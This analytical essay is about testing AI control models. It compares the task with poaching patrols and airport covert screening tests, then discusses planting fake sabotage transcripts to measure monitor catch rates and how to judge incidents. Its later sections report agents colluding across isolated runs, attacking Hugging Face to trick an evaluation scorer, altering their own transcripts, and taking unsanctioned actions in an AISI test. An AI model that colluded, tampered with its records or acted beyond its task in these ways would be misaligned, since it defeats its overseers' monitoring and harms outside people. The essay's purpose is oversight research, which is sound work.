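Gholami, Ford and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Predictive Models for Wildlife Poaching Activity through Controlled Field Test*, added the missing comparison between high-risk and low-risk areas. They labelled 27 areas of Queen Elizabeth in advance, five as high-risk and 22 as low-risk, using a newer model that combined decision trees with a model of how poaching spreads over space and time. Rangers patrolled the areas for eight months without knowing the labels. They found snares 15 times over 130 km in the high-risk areas (0.12 finds per kilometre) and four times over 322 km in the low-risk areas (0.01 per kilometre).

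Gholami and colleagues call the difference significant but give no p-value. If the finds were independent, at least 15 of the 19 would fall in the high-risk areas by chance in only about one in 100,000 tests. But the finds were heavily clustered. Only two of the five high-risk areas had any, and the published mean and standard deviation imply that one of those two had 12 of the 15. Three of the 22 low-risk areas had finds. If we count areas instead of finds, a split at least this favourable to the model would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it depends largely on one area.

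Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, ran larger tests in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They chose areas that had rarely been patrolled, divided them into high-, medium- and low-risk groups, and again hid the labels from the rangers. The table leaves out the medium-risk group.

| Test | Patrolled cells with poaching: high risk | Low risk | Such cells per 100 km: high risk | Low risk |
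|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8.4 | 15.9 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 (47%) | 1 of 13 (8%) | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 (33%) | 0 of 36 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 (32%) | 0 | 9.8 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues report p-values of 0.01 for Murchison Falls as a whole and 0.023 and 0.007 for the two periods in Srepok. The first period at Murchison Falls contributed almost nothing to the overall result there, since the same test on that period alone gives a p-value of about 0.7. All these tests treat cells as independent, but neighbouring cells may well attract the same poachers, so the true p-values are probably higher.

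The result in the first row also reverses when finds are counted per kilometre walked instead of per cell. High-risk cells were more likely to contain signs of poaching, but rangers found fewer cells with signs of poaching per kilometre there. They had walked about 4 km in each high-risk cell and only 1.3 km in each low-risk one, perhaps because they already suspected where poachers would go. Xu and colleagues prefer finds per cell because their model predicts whether a cell contains poaching. But a ranger who walks three times as far in a cell has a better chance of finding something. The Srepok results are stronger evidence because rangers walked similar distances in both kinds of cell, about 2.5 km per high-risk cell and 2.3 km per low-risk cell in the first period.

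The researchers also mention that rangers in Srepok removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with the usual 200 or 300. They criticise the first field test for making the same kind of before-and-after comparison, because staffing and the illegal market change over time. The number of rangers in Srepok had more than doubled between 2016 and 2018.

None of these tests settled whether the predicted rates were accurate, and a control model needs accurate rates. The published results compare high-risk areas with low-risk ones, so they test only whether the model ranks areas correctly. A model that predicted poaching in 90% of high-risk cells and 60% of low-risk ones would have ranked the areas correctly in every row of the table, even though its rates would have been badly wrong.

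The tests were good enough for the conservationists. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) reports that the system, PAWS, is included in the latest update to SMART, the software that many parks already use to record patrols. Rangers have to patrol somewhere, so a correct ranking of areas helps them even if the predicted rates are wrong.

### Snares that nobody finds

A snare in long grass is easy to miss. One of the models that Kar, Ford and colleagues tried gives the chance that rangers detect poaching in a cell after *c* kilometres of patrol as

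1 − exp(−*βc*),

where *β* measures how efficiently they search. Suppose poachers are active in 40% of the cells in each of two districts, and *β* is 0.3. Rangers walk 5 km per cell in one district and half a kilometre in the other, so they detect 78% of the poaching in the first and 14% in the second. Their records show poaching in 31% of cells and 6% of cells. A model fitted to these records would conclude that the first district is more than five times as dangerous, and managers who believed it would send even more patrols there.

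A find is reliable evidence of poaching, but finding nothing may only mean that nobody looked hard enough. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), which describes the development of PAWS, acknowledges that an early version didn't account for this. Xu and colleagues address it by training up to 20 classifiers, each on data that leaves out cells without finds if patrols there fell below a certain length. The data keeps every cell with a find, however short the patrol. They then combine the classifiers. This reduces the bias, but it can't recover poaching where rangers never went.

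The same problem affects the test. The formula can correct the recorded rates for unequal effort in the first period at Murchison Falls. If *β* is 1, the estimated true rates are 34% of high-risk cells and 28% of low-risk ones, which matches the model's ranking. If *β* is 0.3, they are 48% and 64%, which reverses it. Neither estimate is precise, because there were only eight finds between the two groups. But even with many more finds, patrol records alone could not establish which ranking is right without a separate measurement of *β*. The crime research institute NSCR describes an experiment in a South African reserve in which researchers hid fake snares to compare search methods, and notes that few studies have estimated how likely patrols are to detect wildlife crime.

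Deterrence is also hard to measure from patrol records. Dobson, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting deterrence from patrol data*, explain that the usual method plots finds per unit of patrol effort against the amount of effort, using the patrols' own biased records. A fall in finds per kilometre might mean that patrols have deterred poachers, or that poachers have moved their snares or hidden them better. It might also mean that patrols find less in the last few kilometres they cover in a cell than in the first.

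In a control model, the amount of review corresponds to the length of the patrol. A developer that reviews some kinds of agent work more thoroughly will record more incidents there, so an attacker model fitted to those incidents would partly reflect how thoroughly each kind of work was reviewed. A test that used the same reviewers would leave out the incidents they tend to miss, just as OpenAI's forecasts and realised rates both left out what the grader missed.

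### Airports and ferries

Security games first became known for their use against terrorism, not poaching. Police at Los Angeles airport, the US air marshals and the Coast Guard at several large American ports used them to plan patrols. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) point out in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* that most of the deployed systems assumed a perfectly rational attacker, the assumption that did badly in the experiments with volunteers.

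Researchers could not use the deployments to correct that assumption, because there were almost no attacks to compare with the predictions. Suppose terrorists would attack a particular ferry route once in 50 years on average, and a better schedule halves the rate. A decade without an attack would be nearly as likely under the old schedule (82%) as under the new one (90%).

The evidence for these systems therefore comes from sources other than real attacks, such as comparisons showing that a randomised schedule is less predictable than one drawn up by hand, or experiments in which volunteers play the attacker, as in the airport game. Either may be a good reason to adopt a schedule. But an unpredictable schedule can still put guards in the wrong places, and a volunteer who risks a small bonus may choose differently from a terrorist.

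### From poachers to AI agents

A developer could copy the design of the controlled park tests. Its control model would label some kinds of agent work high-risk and others low-risk, and reviewers who did not know the labels would examine both equally thoroughly. The developer would then compare what they found in each group. The comparison is useful only if there is sabotage to find. Rangers at Murchison Falls found signs of poaching in 38 of the 132 cells they patrolled, but if an AI has made only one sabotage attempt or none, reviewers may find nothing in any category, even if the model is good.

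Poachers are also numerous and return repeatedly, so researchers can observe many partly independent decisions about where to attack. A thousand agents running on the same AI model may not decide so independently. Snares stay in the ground until somebody removes them, whereas an AI that alters a research result might leave nothing a reviewer would recognise, and one with access to the logs might delete the evidence. Poachers' motives are also easier to guess, because researchers can map the animals and the distance to the nearest road. They have no comparable map of what a scheming AI would gain from sabotage.

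A developer would therefore have to fit its attacker model to a red team standing in for a scheming AI, much as online workers stood in for poachers. The poaching researchers could tell that their laboratory models predicted real poachers poorly only because they had years of field records, and no developer has such records for scheming AIs. Relying on the attacker model that best fits the red team would be unwise. The developer could instead report the catch rate under several models, including one in which the AI always picks the least protected work. In the two-target example, that attacker always goes to B and meets the guard 35% of the time.

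The developer can also change the safeguards so that the prediction depends less on the attacker model. If the guard in the example spent half the time at each target, 50% of attacks would meet the guard no matter how the attacker chose between A and B. But A, where a successful attack is worth more to the attacker, would get less protection than before.

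## Measuring catch rates in live operation with planted test cases

Incident records leave out the sabotage that reviewers miss, so a developer can't calculate a catch rate from them. Instead, the developer can plant a known number of test cases in its live operation and count how many lead to a confirmed finding, as the researchers in the South African reserve did with fake snares.

### Running the test

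The developer first builds the test cases, which are fabricated transcripts of an agent sabotaging a task it could plausibly have been given. As with a fresh red team, the attacks should be varied and new to the monitor.

The developer has to insert planted cases where the agents' records originate. A case placed directly in the monitor's queue is certain to reach the monitor, so it can't reveal a gap in coverage. The developer should also choose where to plant cases from a list of agent activity that doesn't come from the monitoring system, such as billing records for computing time. A list from the monitoring system would omit any work the system has missed, so the developer would never plant a case there.

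Reviewers can be told that planted cases exist, but not when they will arrive or what they look like. Reviewers who knew this might read more carefully during the test or dismiss a real attack as part of it. A small team outside the review process keeps a sealed list of the cases so that it can step in once a reviewer confirms one, before anybody shuts down a working system. The team deletes the records afterwards because they could otherwise end up in a model's training data.

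For each case, the same team logs whether the record reached the monitor, what suspicion score it got, whether the monitor flagged it, whether a later filter discarded it, and what the reviewer decided. Each entry has a time stamp, so the team can separate the time a case spent in the queue from the time a reviewer took to judge it. Under the earlier registration, a case that a reviewer confirms after more than 48 hours counts as a miss.

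### The same total with three different causes

Suppose the hypothetical developer plants 200 cases over four weeks and its reviewers confirm 110 of them in time. The catch rate is 55%, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 62%, which excludes the predicted 64.8%. The registered range, which also allowed for chance in the original exercise, started at 112 catches, so the model fails by two catches. Under the three-zone rule, the developer has to revise the model.

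The total doesn't indicate what to revise, but the log does. Of the 200 cases, 156 came within the monitor's view (78%). The monitor flagged 125 of those (80%), and the reviewers confirmed 110 of the flagged cases (88%). The monitor and the reviewers performed about as predicted, but coverage was 78% instead of 90%. Since

0.78 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.56,

the gap in coverage explains almost the whole shortfall. The developer can then look up the 44 cases that the monitor never saw. If 30 of them were in work with a new tool whose logs don't reach the monitor, connecting those logs would close most of the gap.

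Other faults could have produced the same 110 catches:

| In view | Flagged | Confirmed | Stage outside its registered range | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 125 | 110 | Coverage (78%) | Connect the missing logs |
| 180 | 122 | 110 | Monitor (68%) | Improve the monitor or lower its threshold |
| 180 | 144 | 110 | Reviewers (76%) | Reduce their workload or rewrite the guidance |

A developer who saw only the total catch rate might spend months improving a monitor that was working as expected. The developer would also miss how low coverage affects the control model's other predictions. An AI that can recognise unmonitored work could misbehave unmonitored in 22% of all activity, more than twice the share the control model assumed.

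### Artificial guns and mock weapons

Airports have used planted test cases for more than two decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes how the United States introduced threat image projection, in which software adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage and records how screeners respond. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that many countries now require it. Screeners who spot the weapon learn immediately that it was artificial, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

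The results are easy to misread. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling data until the sample is large, and using a large library of images that represents the items screeners have to find. It also suggests accounting for each item's difficulty, its viewing angle and the clutter in the bag. A developer would need similar precautions, since a month of easy cases could make it look as if the reviewers had improved.

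Image projection tests only the person at the screen. It can't reveal that a bag bypassed the scanner or that the scanner produces poor images. To test the whole checkpoint, US government auditors carry mock weapons through it. Roth (2015), in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, told senators about such tests at eight airports. Roth was the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that runs the checkpoints. The auditors had no special training, and the results were disappointing at every airport. Roth blamed technology, procedures and human error, and said that some layers of security were missing.

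The failure rates are classified. IFSEC Global, a trade publication, gives 95% for the 2015 tests, and Fortune (2017) cites an unnamed ABC News source who put the rate in a later round at around 80%. Neither figure is official. The DHS Office of Inspector General's unclassified summary of the later round (2017) confirms only weaknesses in screener performance, equipment and procedures.

Roth also said that the TSA had no process for working out why equipment failed a test. Covert tests in 2014 found that the screening of checked baggage had not improved since 2009, although the government had spent more than $550 million on it over that period. Roth did not say that the missing process was why the spending achieved so little, but an agency that doesn't know which part is failing can easily spend money replacing the wrong one.

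In 2015 the TSA found deficiencies in how it ran its own covert tests. *Aviation Security*, a 2019 report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, concluded that the tests had improved but that the agency needed to base more of them on risk and to address the vulnerabilities they exposed. A developer that builds, plants and scores its own test cases may have similar trouble, which is a reason to let outsiders do some of this work.

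### Rare targets are easier to miss

Planted cases also avoid a bias that affects most red-team exercises, where attacks are common and reviewers expect them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern called the prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found a similar pattern when volunteers looked for tools among pictures of other objects. The table gives the share of targets missed, with the prevalence (the share of images containing a target) in brackets.

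| Experiment | Common targets | Less common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, first | 7% (50%) | – | 30% (1%) |
| Wolfe and colleagues, second | 11% (44%) | 25% (10%) | 52% (1%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff | 10% (50%) | 19% (10%) | 31% (2%) |

The invented reviewers confirmed 90% of flagged attacks in the original exercise. Suppose half the transcripts they saw were attacks. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers also found 90% of targets when half the images contained one, but only 69% when 2% did. If the reviewers' performance fell by as much, the predicted catch rate would be about 50% (0.9 for coverage × 0.8 for the monitor × 0.69 for the reviewers), even though coverage and the monitor were unchanged.

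Real sabotage would probably be much rarer than 2%. With 78% coverage, the reviewers get about 780 false alarms a week. If an AI attempted sabotage ten times a year, about six attempts would reach the reviewers, or one for every 6,500 false alarms. The closest data on how often people miss such rare targets come from a smartphone game in which players search luggage for illegal items. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of the game's trials, and the Association for Psychological Science summarises the result in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The sabotage in the example would be about ten times rarer than 0.15%.

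Professional training does not remove the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in newly trained American screeners. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners examined five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many weapons. They did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where weapons were rare again.

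It is less clear how far these results apply to people who read transcripts. Fleck and Mitroff let half of their 20 volunteers correct their previous answer, and those volunteers' final miss rates were 4%, 10% and 10%, which did not vary significantly with prevalence. They had often noticed the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a transcript and can reopen it is unlikely to make that mistake. Still, ten people are too few to rule out an effect of prevalence, and later experiments with realistic luggage images found that the effect remained when people could correct their answers. Evidence from radiology, where people also take their time, is mixed.

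*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers demanded more evidence before reporting one, but they were no worse at telling targets from other items. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of attacks and wrongly confirms 10% of harmless transcripts. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, a moderate shift towards caution could reduce these figures to 78% and 4% without changing the reviewer's ability to tell attacks from harmless transcripts. A developer could therefore respond by instructing reviewers to escalate weaker cases and accept more false confirmations.

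The average effect in Caruso and colleagues' analysis may overstate the effect in this setting. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which often suggests that journals favoured striking results. The effect was also larger when searchers learned after every image whether they had been right, and reviewers of AI transcripts seldom learn what they missed. Inattention may also contribute to misses. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) argues this from an experiment with 60 people. If so, shorter work shifts might help more than new instructions.

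Human reviewers can become complacent after a month with few attacks, but this doesn't affect an AI monitor that scores each transcript separately against a fixed threshold. An exercise full of attacks can therefore accurately estimate the monitor's flag rate and still overstate the reviewers' confirmation rate.

### How planted cases affect the reviewers

Planting cases makes attacks less rare, which can improve detection. In the example, about 31 planted cases a week reach the reviewers along with the 780 false alarms, so roughly 4% of what they read is an attack. Becker and colleagues tested a similar arrangement with students who looked for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of the displays. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among 250 ordinary ones, and told the students the answer after each extra display, the students found more Ts in the ordinary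 displays, and false alarms did not increase.

A developer that planted cases for four weeks and then stopped would therefore have measured the catch rate when the team was unusually alert. The simplest solution is to keep planting cases at a steady rate, so that the team is tested under its normal conditions.

This doesn't help with unfamiliar attacks. In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. In a third experiment, participants looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, which may explain the result. Reviewers who regularly see planted cases of data theft might likewise become quicker to notice data theft but no quicker to notice an altered research result. The measured catch rate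 would then be too high for any kind of sabotage the developer hadn't thought to plant. To estimate the difference, the developer could reserve one family of attacks, plant only a few of them each month, and compare their confirmation rate with that of the routine cases once it has enough data.

Other studies give less reason to expect any benefit. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt to reduce the prevalence effect, which tested seven methods. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images improved detection no more than having two people screen each image. A developer would be wise to use planted cases for measurement and treat any extra alertness as a bonus.

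Airport screeners get feedback immediately, but a developer should delay it until the test is over, or reviewers will learn to recognise planted cases by their style. The delay probably does little harm, because in Becker and colleagues' fourth experiment the extra targets appeared to help mainly by making targets seem more common.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

GovAI's report on offline monitoring, the product of a 2026 fellowship, found that only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had published anything about their offline monitoring of their own agents. Both test their monitors on synthetic attacks. GovAI argues that outsiders can't work out from the published results how well the whole process performs. Anthropic's figure, described earlier, measures performance only up to the monitor's flag. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently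 flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

Suppose agents misbehave in 100 transcripts, blatantly in 20 and subtly in 80. Employees report ten of the blatant cases. The monitor flags all 20 blatant cases and 30 of the subtle ones, so it catches 100% of the reported cases but only 50% of all cases. Checking the monitor against employee reports would be much more informative if employees were as likely to report subtle cases as blatant ones, but there is little reason to expect that.

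GovAI makes five recommendations, and a log of planted cases would supply most of the figures they call for.

| GovAI's recommendation | Figure in the example |
|---|---|
| Report the share of outputs monitored, for each type of deployment | About 78% overall |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | 125 of 200, or 62.5% |
| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | 110 of 125, or 88% |
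| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Taken from the time stamps |
| Make synthetic attacks similar to hypothetical real ones | No single figure |

Multiplying the second and third figures gives the full catch rate, provided the planted cases entered where agents' records originate. If the developer fed the cases straight to the monitor, readers would also have to multiply by the coverage.

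### Resemblance to real attacks

GovAI's fifth recommendation is the hardest to meet, and its report notes that the second and third figures are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. Suppose 160 of the 200 planted cases were blunt attacks and 40 were subtle, and the safeguards caught 104 blunt attacks (65%) and six subtle ones (15%). The overall catch rate would again be 55%. If a scheming AI attempted only subtle sabotage, the relevant figure would be 15%, and the 55% would mostly reflect the developer's choice of cases. Reporting the catch rate for each family of attacks at least lets readers apply their own assumptions about what a real attacker would do.

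Randomly placed test cases measure only the average catch rate, so the developer can also plant extra cases in the situations it considers most dangerous, such as weekends or tasks that no reviewer understands well, and report those results separately.

Planted cases can also look artificial. If an invented attack is spliced clumsily into a genuine transcript, the monitor may flag the splice rather than the attack, which would make the measured catch rate too high. The developer can check for this by asking people or another AI model to pick the spliced transcript out of a pair, much as OpenAI's researchers tested their simulated coding sessions. To isolate the effect of the splicing, both transcripts should be harmless, and one should be spliced in the same way as the planted cases. If the judges do no better than guessing, the monitor is probably not detecting the planted cases by their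 splicing. This check doesn't test whether the sabotage itself is realistic, because the developer has no examples of sabotage by a scheming AI to compare it with.

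## Judging which incidents count against the model

Real incidents, in which AI agents break their developers' rules during live work or testing, can involve kinds of sabotage that the developer has not thought of and so could not include in planted test cases. But nobody designs an incident as a test, so it is often unclear which of a control model's predictions it bears on, if any. After an embarrassing incident, the developer will be tempted to dismiss it as irrelevant, and critics will be tempted to treat it as refuting the whole model. Both are harder to do if the developer registers its rules for interpreting incidents along with its predictions.

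### Reading an incident

The developer first decides whether the incident was sabotage, an unauthorised shortcut or an error. Anthropic defines sabotage as a misuse of access that makes a later catastrophe more likely. An agent takes an unauthorised shortcut if it knowingly breaks a rule to finish its task or get a better score. It makes an error if it doesn't realise that it is breaking a rule. As with the red team's attempts, the people who make this judgement shouldn't know whether the monitor flagged the incident.

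The distinction between shortcuts and sabotage matters because the model's attempt rate counts only sabotage. A shortcut doesn't contradict a prediction that the AI will never attempt sabotage, but it can still count against the safeguards. If they missed a shortcut that the agent made little effort to hide, they would probably miss careful sabotage too, unless the monitor had instructions to look only for sabotage. Catching such a shortcut would be only weak evidence that they could catch a saboteur.

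Next, the developer checks whether the model covers the setting where the incident happened. A model fitted to monitored coding work makes no prediction about a cybersecurity test that runs with the monitors off. An incident in that test isn't evidence against the predicted catch rate, but it shows that some of the risk lies outside the model. The developer should list the covered settings in advance and publish how many incidents it excluded, because a model can be accurate in those settings even if half of a year's incidents happen elsewhere.

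The developer then works out which prediction or auxiliary assumption the incident contradicts.

| What happened | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| The agent's work never reached the monitor | The predicted coverage |
| The monitor or a reviewer saw the act and let it pass | The predicted catch rate |
| The AI attempted sabotage where the attacker model predicts none | The attacker model |
| Several agents acted together | The assumption that attempts are independent |
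| The agent's record differs from what it did | The assumption that records are faithful |
| The response took days | The predicted harm before the first catch |

A single miss is weak evidence against a predicted rate. The model in the running example predicts that 35.2% of attempts will go uncaught, and a rival model with a catch rate of 40% predicts 60%, so one miss favours the rival by only 1.7 to one. Five independent misses in a row would favour it by about 14 to one, provided the developer counted catches as carefully as misses. But one incident is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, such as a claim that all agent activity reaches the monitor.

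Finally, the developer records who or what caught the incident and how long that took. The safeguards get credit only if they caught it in time, so an attack that a victim reports, or that a search of old transcripts uncovers months later, counts as a miss.

Answering these questions requires more information than companies usually publish. METR has urged companies to log such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

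### What belongs in the log

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA proposed a definition of a control incident in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*: an occurrence in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so the definition excludes attacks by a stand-in following a red team's orders and actions by an agent that a hacker has hijacked. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

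The definition doesn't mention motive, so it covers sabotage, shortcuts and some errors alike. That makes it suitable for deciding what to log, but the developer still has to sort the entries before comparing them with a control model.

Near-misses need their own rule, as an event OpenAI disclosed on 18 November shows. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports that an agent wrote scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that this was a side effect of training its models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. The registration has to specify beforehand whether writing such scripts counts as an attempt.

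Without a common definition of an incident, totals are almost impossible to compare. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. In a November lawsuit, California's attorney general alleged at least 80 cyber incidents at OpenAI alone (*California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, The Vanguard USA). No court has tested that allegation.

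### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

By June, METR had collected 44 incidents from across the industry in which agents knowingly acted against the user's intention. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives their sources:

| Source | Incidents | How METR got them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own evaluations | 18 | Picked the most interesting from a quick review |
| Anthropic's system cards (reports on new models) | 21 | Searched public documents for detailed accounts |
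| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | The same search |
| Companies that stayed anonymous | 2 | The companies chose to share them |

METR grades each incident for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers behaviour within the task, and the highest covers resistance to an active human investigation or shutdown. These tiers suit a control model because the developer can compare an incident's tier with the safeguards it has in place. An AI grader, Claude Opus 4.7, then ranks incidents within each tier. Seven of the incidents involve Opus 4.7, so a second grader would be a useful check.

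Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no incident in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if it had been applied.

This claim is weaker than it may seem, because "if applied" assumes full coverage and "could catch" doesn't give a catch rate. The selection of incidents also favours the conclusion. Suppose agents had caused 60 incidents and erased the evidence of 16. A catalogue of the other 44 would contain only incidents that monitoring could catch, and readers couldn't know about the rest. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

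The numbers can't be used as rates either. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations but listed only 18 incidents from them. Anthropic's system cards supplied seven times as many incidents as OpenAI's post, perhaps only because Anthropic published more detail. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that companies in the underlying assessment could also withdraw at any point without anyone announcing it, and that they could redact or anonymise their own non-public information.

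METR tentatively plans a similar assessment for late 2026. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a smaller review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's report, so they could not independently find incidents that Anthropic had missed.

### Seven hundred agents that were not independent

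The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 contradicted two assumptions that a control model can easily make implicitly. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to isolate them from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack.

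The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. Under the procedure above, it was an unauthorised shortcut, whether or not these agents count as scheming. But corrupting an evaluation would also be sabotage by Anthropic's definition if the developer relied on the result to decide whether a model was safe.

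OpenAI ran the evaluation without its misalignment monitors, so the incident refutes any control model that assumed those monitors covered all of OpenAI's internal agents. It isn't evidence about how often the monitors miss an attack.

It is also strong evidence against treating agents as independent. If 700 attackers each had an independent 35.2% chance of going uncaught, the chance that all of them would go uncaught is 0.352⁷⁰⁰, which is less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. If they instead all work in one environment, and one environment in ten is unmonitored, the chance is about 10%.

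The attempt rate changes as well. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the main message board during the attack quickly joined in, so an agent's chance of attacking depended heavily on what its peers were doing. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agents a week and correctly expects one attack a week on average. If the agents act independently, only about 0.06% of weeks will have more than five attacks. If they copy one another, the same average could come from 700 attacks in one week and none in the other 699. About 93% of years would then pass without an attack, and the harm in the remaining years could far exceed anything predicted by a model that assumes independence.

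The simple attacker model from game theory compares an agent's own gain *g* with its own loss *L*. But some of these agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. A penalty on the individual agent would deter such agents less than the formula implies.

### Records that were not faithful

A monitor that reads transcripts can catch only what the transcripts show. In roughly 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues evaluated, parts of the transcript did not match the agent's actions. The alterations they saw were small in scale, and at least 20% of the agents in their data expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases they examined, the agents said they aimed to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but human investigators use the same records.

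If altered records hid a random 7% of sabotage attempts, the example's catch rate would fall only from 64.8% to 60.3%. But an agent would alter the records of its sabotage and leave those of its ordinary work alone, so the share of sabotage hidden from the monitor could be far higher than the share of altered transcripts. The 7% may also be too low, since it leaves out any alterations the investigators didn't notice.

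If the records of planted test cases accurately show the sabotage, those cases won't reveal whether records of real work are inaccurate. The developer needs a separate check, such as comparing transcripts with logs that agents can't change. It should register the accuracy of the records as an auxiliary assumption, and treat a mismatch as a reason to suspend the predicted catch rate for that kind of work.

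### How the reading changed during the investigation

Early accounts gave a different motive. The Decoder reported in July that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had assumed the same. She later described this as one of five things she had got wrong beforehand. She had also expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, and had thought that reports of agents leaving notes for one another might be garbled. She had not expected the agents to make sacrifices for their peers or to go to such lengths to manipulate their transcripts.

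The investigators discovered the altered transcripts only on the fifth of their six days at OpenAI, which had originally invited them for two. If they had left after two days, their report probably wouldn't have questioned whether the records were accurate. A developer should therefore mark its first reading of an incident as provisional and set a date to review it.

Six days was still very little time to investigate such a large incident. The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI models, which they describe as often unreliable. One investigator told The Indian Express that the models tended to believe the rogue agents' reasoning. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except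 where they note it.

OpenAI also limited the investigation mostly to the week of the attack, which excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris thinks that compromise is probably more important for judging the incident's severity. He heads Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that supplied one of the three investigators. The published account is therefore good evidence that agents can cooperate and alter records, but weak evidence that they did nothing worse.

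Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. The attack began on 11 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity eight days later, on 19 July. The delay was much longer if measured from the first related intrusions, since The Indian Express describes about two months of unnoticed activity. The registration should specify the starting point for measuring the delay, or the developer can choose whichever gives the shorter figure.

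### An incident count with a denominator

Most incident reports don't include how many times nothing went wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published such a figure in August for a cybersecurity evaluation it had run 122 times with seven models in late July. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam).

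That is 8.2% of runs, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. They may not have been, because iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one agent tried to share resources and coordinate with agents in other runs.

The 8.2% average also hides large differences between models, so it would badly mislead a developer deploying Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. That model accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. If AISI had divided the runs equally, each model would have had about 17 runs, and Mythos 5 would have misbehaved in roughly half of them.

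Neither figure is an attempt rate for ordinary work. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Out-Law, a legal news service, points out that AISI also had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. A control model for a closed, monitored environment makes no prediction about this setting.

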